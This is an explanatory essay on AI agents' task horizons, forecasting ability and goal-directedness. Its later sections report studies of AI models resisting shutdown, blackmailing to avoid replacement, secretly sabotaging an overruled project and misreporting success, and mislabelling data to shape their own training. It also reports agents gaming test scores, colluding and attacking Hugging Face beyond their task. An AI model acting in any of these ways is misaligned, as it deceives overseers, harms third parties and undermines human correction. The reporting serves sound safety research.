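Agents now do jobs that take far more steps than walking across a grid. The best-known measure of how long a task they can complete is the *time horizon* published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success at a task from how long the task takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

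METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

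By May 2026, the best models were too capable for the tasks to measure well, and METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase per year.

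Models did worse on the tasks in the update that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal proportional increases in the horizon may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A tenfold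 increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Everyday work is messier than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's data with internal figures from two AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

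An agent can finish a week-long task without a week-long plan. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. An agent can do this by changing something, running the tests and reacting to the result, much as Shakey's monitor checked each step. The ability to finish long tasks may therefore depend more on good feedback than on forecasting far ahead. But if an action can't be undone, feedback comes too late to correct it.

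### Do agents foresee side effects?

STRIPS could predict that pushing a box would scratch the floor only if someone had specified that effect. A language model might do better because it was trained on a lot of text about scratched floors, but several tests from November 2026 suggest that language models can't reliably predict the effects of their own actions.

*MongoBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict which records their own database queries will match. MongoDB, a widely used database, has some unintuitive matching rules. For example, a search for records whose price is not 5 also returns records with no price, so an agent that used this search to choose what to delete would delete those too. All four models tested misjudged some queries that combined such rules. The kind of rule affected accuracy more than the number of rules or records. Giving the models a sheet of the rules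 helped unevenly. Even letting the database work out the answer did not prevent every error, because a model could silently rewrite the query before running it.

Some agents write out what they expect to happen before they choose an action. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) found, in a simulated household, that much of the benefit came from restating what the agent already knew. Notes that recalled the history took less computation and could provide part of that benefit. The paper warns that an agent that relies on an optimistic simulation may act when the action's preconditions don't hold, whereas STRIPS always checked preconditions against its own model first.

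Even reading can have side effects. Suppose an assistant may revise its sealed bid only until it opens a rival's. If it opens the rival's bid first to be thorough, it can no longer correct its own. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) gives agents tasks with similar "trap reads", which can permanently prevent a change the agent needs to make. To avoid one, the agent has to predict how reading will limit what it can do later. Most benchmarks reward agents for gathering information before they act, and the paper reports no known earlier benchmark in which a read changes the agent's later options.

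*MongoBench* recommends that agents run an exact checker when doing so takes little compute, and use its answer word for word. Programs whose rules people wrote would then do part of the forecasting again, as in STRIPS. This would work for a database query or a code change, but nobody has an exact checker for how customers will react to a price rise.

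## How well can AI systems forecast events?

An agent considering a price rise has to forecast how customers will react because it can't calculate their reaction exactly. A single case is weak evidence of how well AI systems do this. If a system gives an event a 70% chance and the event doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been good. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together.

### Scoring a forecast

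The usual measure is the *Brier score*. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract it from the forecast, square the difference, and average over all *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Suppose a system makes three forecasts, and only the first event happens.

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates rise | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
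| Dockers strike | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| A minister resigns | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The average score is 0.18. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one that always answered 50% would score 0.25. The scoring rule also rewards honest estimates. If a system estimates that an event is 70% likely, its expected score is 0.21 if it answers 70%, 0.25 if it answers 50%, and 0.30 if it answers 100%.

A score below 0.25 can still be unimpressive, because "no" is the right answer to most questions on many forecasting sites. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) used 3,000 settled questions from the betting site Polymarket. On the more recent questions, a forecaster that always predicted the overall share of "yes" answers would have scored about 0.216. Four Claude models given only the question, without search, scored between 0.183 and 0.192, and newer versions did no better than older ones.

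Another risk with questions about past events is that the model's training text may contain the answer, or a search may turn up a page written after the event (Xu, Tang and colleagues, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, 2026). The best-known tests therefore use questions about events that haven't happened yet.

The human standard in these tests is the *superforecaster*, a person with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. Harford (2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts in the 1980s and found that the predictions were barely better than chance. Tetlock later identified a small group of skilled forecasters, whom he called superforecasters.

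### How a forecasting system works

Most AI forecasters are language model agents that search and calculate until they are ready to give a probability. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, describe a system from the company Cassi that works in stages:

1. It breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries for them.
2. It fetches recent pages and discards those that are irrelevant or out of date.
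3. Several language models each make a forecast.
4. Another model reads their reasoning and settles on a final probability.
5. If the question has a price on a prediction market and the forecast is far from it, a model reviews the forecast and may change it.

The company xAI did something much simpler. It gave its model Grok the question and some ordinary tools, collected eight forecasts, and averaged them.

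Averaging forecasts helps because squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight. If an event happens, forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 score 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13, while the averaged forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09. An averaged forecast never scores worse than the average of the separate scores, though it can score worse than the best of them.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes asking FutureSearch's AI forecasting system whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system used subagents, cited 212 sources, and gave a probability of 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is reassuring, but they may all have relied on the same reasoning, and nobody can score the forecasts until 2040.

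AI systems' main advantage in forecasting is probably that they can do research quickly and at length. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) says a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He works with Preseen, a company whose agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. He also says that agents can't open some web pages and that they sometimes mishandle probabilities or are too confident in their own reasoning.

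### From a clear gap to a likely tie

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. It releases a set of 500 questions every two weeks. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and Wikipedia. One example is whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. The other half are *market questions* from prediction platforms, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

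*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that in October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. These are Brier scores, where lower is better, adjusted for difficulty because the humans and the models answered different questions. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. By January 2026 the gap between superforecasters and the best model was 0.017.

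AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, a little earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July. Cassi's system came closest to the superforecasters overall. If the two were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap like the one observed about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%, so the institute couldn't rule out a tie for them either. On market questions, Cassi ranked slightly above the superforecasters.

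ForecastBench now reports results on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Harford gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning. All four scores are closer to 50 than to 100.

The institute cautioned that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the statistical method linking them to today's questions becomes less reliable with time. It added that the results may change as more events are settled, and that the margins of error overlap so much that the data fit a tie better than an AI lead. It planned to collect new predictions from superforecasters in autumn 2026, and Harford wrote in October that the institute was still gathering human forecasts.

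### Is the tie real?

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the comparison understates superforecasters' ability, though Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells their predictions. The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. On the other hand, ForecastBench uses the median of their answers, and a crowd's median usually beats a typical member. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October post thought this was unfair to a single model. That objection applies less to Cassi, which also combines several forecasters.

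The questions may also favour machines, because many dataset questions reward looking up figures and checking how often something has happened before. The institute agrees that language models may have an advantage on such questions. Good Judgment adds that some market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

A system could also pass the human mark by luck. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster points out that with enough attempts, some system eventually will. By August 2026, ForecastBench had tested more than 500 entries.

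The most awkward objection concerns prices. On the main leaderboard, forecasters see the market's price for each market question, which is already a good forecast. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and in 26 of 122 cases it gave the exact price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, worked out what a forecaster would score by simply repeating the price:

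| Forecaster, market questions only | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

After correcting for the number of entries, Dominus found that 442 of 527 did worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it. The superforecasters had also seen the prices. When tested individually, Cassi and the superforecasters seem to beat the price, and Dominus thinks individual tests are fair because other people had already singled them out. But the institute chose Cassi because it was near the top of the same leaderboard, so its score may still partly reflect luck.

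The scores in the table can't be compared with those from other months, because the scale depends on the average difficulty of all the questions so far. For example, the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, even though their forecasts hadn't changed.

### Professionals against bots

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a series called FutureEval that avoids several of these problems. Ten professional forecasters answer new questions each season, so the human forecasts are never out of date. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals had three days for each of 99 questions and could discuss them, while the bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus chose the ten bots for the team by their scores on other questions, so luck on the shared questions couldn't get a bot selected.

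When an event happens, the bots' head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

A score of 0 means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column below converts each average score into the probability the bots would have given the actual outcome if the professionals had given it 60%.

| Season | Bots' average score | Clearly more than luck? | Bots' probability, against 60% |
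|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes | 54% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no | 55% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes | 50% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | yes | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no | 60% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a *p*-value of 0.935 for the latest gap. If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time. This doesn't prove they are equally good, since the margin of error in spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which could easily hide a small real lead. But the gap is no longer as large as it was in 2025.

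Four of the ten human professionals beat every bot in the summer series, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Adding more bots to a team didn't help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, presumably because the weak bots pulled the combined forecast away from the good bots' forecasts.

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI had won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is an open contest of about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI system came third. Partway through the summer contest, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning it.

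Winning a tournament of about fifty questions takes a good deal of luck. Preseen-Chestnut, one of the leading bots in spring, was in 40th place during the summer. Rankings also depend on who else is counted. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a Claude model running on Metaculus's standard prompt came 33rd of all 1,130 participants in the spring Cup, and also 33rd of the 54 who answered most of the questions.

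The near tie on short-range questions with clear answers is well supported, because FutureEval found it without using the 2024 baseline or letting bots see their opponents' answers. It is less clear whether AI can improve on market forecasts. Harford and Good Judgment both mention a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system predicted US interest rate decisions as well as the market did, but no better. Someone who only wants a good probability may not mind if a system relies on market prices. But an agent choosing what to do usually can't rely on them, because nobody runs a market on the effects of its possible actions, such as raising its prices next week.

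### Forecasting the results of an action

An agent that plans needs a forecast for each option. Cheap forecasts help, since at $8 each it could compare twenty options for $160. But predicting the results of an action is a different problem from predicting an event, and past records can mislead.

Suppose a shop has kept records for 40 weeks. It tended to raise its prices in busy weeks.

| | Busy weeks that met the sales target | Quiet weeks that met it | All weeks |
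|---|---|---|---|
| Prices raised | 12 of 15 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Prices left alone | 5 of 5 (100%) | 6 of 15 (40%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |

If we know only that the shop raised its prices in a given week, a 65% chance that it met its target is a good forecast. But a planner would be wrong to treat this as a reason to raise prices, because doing so lowered the chance of meeting the target by 20 percentage points in both busy and quiet weeks. The overall success rate looks better for weeks with price rises only because most of them were busy weeks.

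*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes conditional forecasts from causal ones. For example, a bad economy may help the opposition win an election and then continue into the next year, so an opposition victory can predict a bad economy without causing one. To choose its own actions, a planner needs causal forecasts.

One way to get them is to compare similar cases, as the table does. Ten yes-or-no factors give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which is far too many for a human team to work through, but a machine could do it given enough computing power. The method still fails if somebody leaves out a factor that matters.

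Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025, and that the systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement, and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. The institute was preparing a new test and planned to study causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which they can't do with real events such as a shop changing its prices.

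### Forecasts that change the outcome

Even a forecast about something else can become an action once people respond to it. Computer scientists call this *performative prediction*. Suppose a warehouse has an 80% chance of running out of a part if nobody does anything. The manager reads a published forecast and orders more stock the higher it is, so that the real chance becomes

0.8 − 0.6 × forecast.

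If the system announces 80%, the manager orders a lot and the real chance falls to 32%. The only accurate announcement is 50%, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. To find that number, the system has to predict the manager's reaction as well as the stock.

When a forecast affects the outcome, more than one forecast can be accurate. For example, a bank's customers might withdraw their money if a trusted system says the bank will probably fail. The bank might then fail 99% of the time after a forecast of 99%, but only 5% of the time after a forecast of 5%. Both forecasts are accurate, but they have different expected Brier scores. When a probability *p* is exactly right, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0099 for the 99% forecast and 0.0475 for the 5% forecast. Lower scores are better, so the system would score better by forecasting 99%, even though that forecast makes the bank much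 more likely to fail.

This incentive arises if training rewards a system for the accuracy of forecasts that people have acted on, because the training could then favour announcements that make the world easier to predict. A system that chose its announcements for that effect would be planning. A forecaster that only predicted from records wouldn't have this incentive. Xu and colleagues list feedback between forecasts and outcomes among the problems researchers still have to solve.

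A planner can also avoid having to forecast an event by controlling it. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who observes that we can be sure where someone will be tomorrow only if we put them there. Once the robot had barricaded the corridor door, its results no longer depended on whether the caretaker would come at noon, so it didn't need to predict that. An agent that forecasts badly may therefore have more reason to seek control over its surroundings, if it can get it.

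### How far ahead can anyone see?

Even the best possible forecaster will make some error. If an event has a 90% chance given everything that anyone could know, a forecast of 90% has an expected Brier score of 0.09, and no other forecast has a better one. Nobody knows how close the best forecasters already are to this minimum on political questions. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted on Astral Codex Ten, think that trained people are close to it, and they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better on geopolitical events such as elections. A tie between AI and superforecasters is consistent with their view, but also with the view that AI will surpass them. If the systems keep improving over the next year or two, Kapoor and Narayanan will have been wrong.

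In *chaotic* systems, such as the weather, small differences grow quickly. Suppose we know a storm's position to within 1 kilometre, the error doubles every day, and a forecast is useless once the error reaches 1,000 kilometres. The forecast then lasts about ten days. Measuring the starting position ten times more accurately adds only a little over three days, and measuring it a hundred times more accurately adds less than seven. More intelligence can improve the measurements and the model, but each extra day requires halving the starting error again.

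A further difficulty with long-range questions about society is that forecasters get little practice. They get feedback on their inflation forecasts every month, but on a forecast about the world in 2040 only once. Conditions may also change so much that past frequencies stop being a guide. This seems to be true of AI progress, which Alexander says the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous list of questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI solved one that autumn.

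Within these limits, machines can forecast very well without having any goals. For example, the US National Hurricane Center works with Google DeepMind on AI models that forecast hurricanes. If a new model were as accurate three days ahead as earlier models were two days ahead, the extra day would be the same gain as halving the starting error in the storm example.

A weather-forecasting network learns from past records to predict what the atmosphere will do next. It has a world model, but it doesn't compare actions or pursue a goal. If a storm turns toward a city, the network only updates its forecast. The forecast doesn't affect the storm, but it may affect how many people are in the storm's path, because officials who want to get people out in time use it to decide whom to evacuate.

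## Do present systems pursue goals that nobody gave them?

A weather-forecasting network has no goals, but a language model agent works toward the goal in its instructions. It may also be working toward other goals, which researchers have to infer from what it does.

### Scoring behaviour against a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may say a system has a goal when this helps us predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned his idea into a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. In their example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or its right and runs toward it 80% of the time. An observer who knows nothing about mice gives each direction a probability of 50%. An observer who supposes that the mouse wants cheese but makes mistakes gives 80% to the direction of the cheese. The score is how much better the second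 observer predicts, on a logarithmic scale:

(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that runs at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, since that is just as unlikely to be an accident. The name comes from a rule that the second observer must assume the mouse is as random as its success rate allows, so the prediction relies only on the supposed goal.

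The score covers only the goals that somebody chose to test, so it can be misleadingly low for an agent that pursues a different one. Conversely, a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt gets the maximum score for the goal of writing exactly what it writes, much as the twitching robot maximised a utility function made to fit its twitches.

MacDermott and colleagues also proved a result that shows why instrumental goals are hard to tell from final ones. Suppose a robot's actions at night can affect tomorrow's deliveries only through how full its battery is in the morning. Its behaviour at night will then score at least as high for wanting a full battery as for wanting to make deliveries. To tell the two goals apart, someone has to change the circumstances, for example by cancelling the deliveries and seeing whether the robot still charges.

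Clumsiness can look like a lack of interest, too. Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps failing may lack the ability and not the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared what each model achieved with what it could have achieved by using its full ability:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full ability − random result)

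In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were imprecise. The researchers had already tested how accurately it measured a block when measuring was its only task. Suppose picking blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow 19 cm, and it builds one of 18 cm. It scores 0.75, because it gained 3 of the 4 cm that its skill would allow over random picking.

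Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then went ahead after measuring each one once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved the block towers it built, but it still fell short of full goal-directedness.

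Everitt and colleagues measured only how hard models worked toward the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may not be trying hard, or it may have a learned goal that competes with the task, such as keeping its answers short. Either way, the models of early 2025 tended to do too little for their assigned goals, while some agents in the summer of 2026 did far too much.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. A mouse that approaches a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it may want the cheese only if it can eat it today. The observer has to decide which of these goals to test. Researchers who look inside a network face a similar decision, because they have to choose examples of goal-directed systems before they can train a probe to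 recognise them. The usual measures also assume a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, one that walks away may have lost the scent or may be bluffing, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues similarly call their score a measure of evidence. But some descriptions fit better than others. The description "it fetches boxes" is wrong if the robot brings a red chair. There may be no fact about whether the mouse wants cheese or food in general, but we could still show that it has no interest in the clock on the wall. A rough answer like this is often enough when we are worried that an agent might harm somebody.

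### Blackmail in an invented company

Researchers can look for unwanted goals by inventing a situation in which an agent would gain from bad behaviour. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the best-known example, from Anthropic. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's email. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model could accept its replacement or threaten to expose the engineer.

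Anthropic tested whether 16 models from several companies would resort to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. In a more extreme version of the test, an executive planned to replace the model and had aims that conflicted with its assigned goal. Most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved his life.

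Anthropic called this last setup "extremely contrived" and said it had deliberately left the models a choice between failure and harm. The rates therefore show what these models did when they had only those two options, but they give very little indication of how often an agent in ordinary use would face such a choice.

No one had told the models to protect themselves. If a model had a job to do, an instrumental goal would be enough to explain the blackmail, just as it explained the box-moving robot's barricade. But Anthropic now thinks that the behaviour came mainly from the models' first stage of training, on text, and that later training did too little to discourage it (*Teaching Claude why*, May 2026). If so, the models may have learned to value their own survival, or to play the part that the story seemed to call for.

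Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never resorted to blackmail in this test. This could be partly because the test is now famous. However, Anthropic also greatly reduced blackmail in experiments on models that had finished their first stage of training before it published the scenario, so those models can't have read about it there. A perfect score on one test is still limited evidence, and Anthropic says its audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

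### Will a model let people switch it off?

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research ran a simpler test, summarised in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). They asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model in a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

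An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told that shutdown came first even if the task was unfinished, but only 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over absolutely everything else.

Thorstad doesn't think the study shows that a dangerous AI would be hard to switch off. It used a single task, in which carrying on did no harm. Only one of the 13 models kept resisting at a high rate after a plain instruction to comply. He does accept that the study gives some evidence that today's leading models resist shutdown in some situations.

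In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated the reason with a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their standard for compliance was stricter. The model had to accept the shutdown at once, and trying to hand in its answers first counted as a failure.

| Situation | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
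| Instruction to comply if a shutdown message comes | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown outranks the task, and how to carry it out | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time in the last three situations, in 500 runs each. When Gemini disobeyed the plain instruction to comply, its written reasoning always included a statement that it had to finish the task or save its progress, and often a question about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

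The last row of the table is the most informative because, like cancelling the robot's deliveries, it removes the task as a reason to resist. A model that valued its own survival would still have a reason to resist after finishing the maths, but no model resisted at that point. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that it was unclear to the models which of two instructions took priority. They don't rule out a mild preference for survival, but think the test is too sensitive to wording to detect one.

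In the comments on the investigators' post, a reader objected that this misses what is worrying. He argued that the model works out that being switched off would stop it from finishing, and only for now gives more weight to explicit instructions. Nobody can write an explicit instruction against every harmful sub-goal an agent might derive. One of the investigators answered by distinguishing a narrow form of this reasoning ("shutdown would stop me from doing *this* task") from a general tendency to preserve oneself that training might produce. The narrow form is enough to explain the results. The reader replied that he had been worried about the narrow form all along.

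It seems that the test gives almost no support to the idea that these models had learned to value survival, but is a clear case of an instrumental goal that nobody stated. Clear wording removed the goal here, but the people who wrote the instructions knew exactly which sub-goal to exclude.

### What newer models do when they object

Newer models showed a different kind of goal in tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched simulated workplaces for cases where models from six companies disobeyed their instructions or helped with something harmful. In one scenario, the model works as a research agent on a project that will remove another AI's ability to say that it withdraws its consent. The agent has objected, and the project leader has overruled it.

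Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it made the training have no effect, reported success, and disclosed this only after the project leader asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The ten other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, though they often stopped or changed the work without permission and told the team.

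The scenario supplied part of the motive, because the objections were in old messages that the model had supposedly written. Gemini may have been continuing the role they set up. In 12 of the 20 runs, its output also included a statement that the situation might be a test. Twenty runs are too few to show whether this made it more likely to act secretly.

A second experiment comes closer to isolating a goal. Lynch and colleagues gave models records in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because it would have helped a government spy on its citizens. They asked only whether the model had followed the instruction, so the right label was "non-compliant". They then varied one sentence, about what would happen to the label:

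- *When "non-compliant" labels would train future models not to refuse*, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 74.4% of the time.
- *When "compliant" labels would count against future models instead*, the rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%.

The models changed their labels depending on what the labels would cause, even though the records and the right answer stayed the same. That fits the definition of a goal quite closely. The assigned goal was to label accurately, so protecting the habit of refusing was an additional goal. It wasn't a means to accurate labelling, since it made the labels worse. It was presumably learned, and partly intended, because Anthropic wants Claude to care about harm. But Anthropic's published principles for Claude forbid it to influence training in ways that nobody has approved.

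Most of the wrong labels disappeared when the models could decline to answer, but some remained, including 26.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers. A stricter definition of "compliant" cut Mythos Preview's rate to 6.7%, so the models may sometimes have honestly read the word as "ethical". But confusion about the definition can't explain why the rate depended so heavily on the consequences.

Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong labels, but Lynch and colleagues chose records about matters Claude models tend to treat as morally important. They warn against ranking models by any of their rates, because they were looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios until they found some.

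Models don't always behave as if they had a settled goal. In another scenario, the founder of a failed company wants to keep his investors from learning about a payment to himself. GPT-5.5 altered the company's records for him in 13 of 20 runs. In one run, it instead warned the investors without his knowledge, after he had told it to stop. If GPT-5.5 has a goal concerning fraud, small differences between runs can reverse how it acts on that goal.

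### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Their findings appeared in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

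OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular weakness and was told it would fail if it got in any other way. Breaking in through the assigned weakness was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that was unusually persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

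The agents were supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, usually after getting stuck on an impossible task, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They worked together on ways to get a passing score without doing the task as instructed. About 700 joined the attack.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives the first explanation, that the agents were after the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that most were more interested in how the test was scored. They had AI agents read the records of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour and list every motive that appeared in their written reasoning:

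| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

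About 60 of the agents acted mainly to understand the scoring, and about 30 acted mainly to find solutions or other agents' records.

Like the STRIPS plan for turning on the light, the attack made sense only under a false model of the world. The agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a program would check *how* they had reached their answers, but OpenAI wasn't using such a check. Agents on the shared board had worked out within hours how to produce the right answers illegitimately, and submitting those answers would have been enough to pass.

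Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One refused to take part. Another continued its attack but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. One agent asked the group whether it could email a real person to request access to some data, and dropped the idea after a second agent objected that this would be manipulative. A more typical agent noted that the attack was out of scope and continued with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". A handful considered telling a human, but none did.

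A large share of the agents, including the main organisers, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended them, so it isn't clear what they would have done next. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### One incident, two readings

The simpler reading is that the agents pursued an assigned goal too hard. Nearly all of them had a goal connected with passing their test, and attacking Hugging Face was an instrumental goal, as "robot in B" was for STRIPS.

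That reading isn't quite right, because the instructions told the agents to use one particular weakness, and the task was impossible whatever they learned about the scoring. The attack could only help them get a passing score, which the instructions didn't ask for. An agent devoted to the task as written would have reported that it couldn't be done. These agents seem to have been pursuing the score, which is close to the assigned goal in the way that fetching red things is close to fetching boxes. If so, the goal was learned, although the investigators didn't study how training might have produced it.

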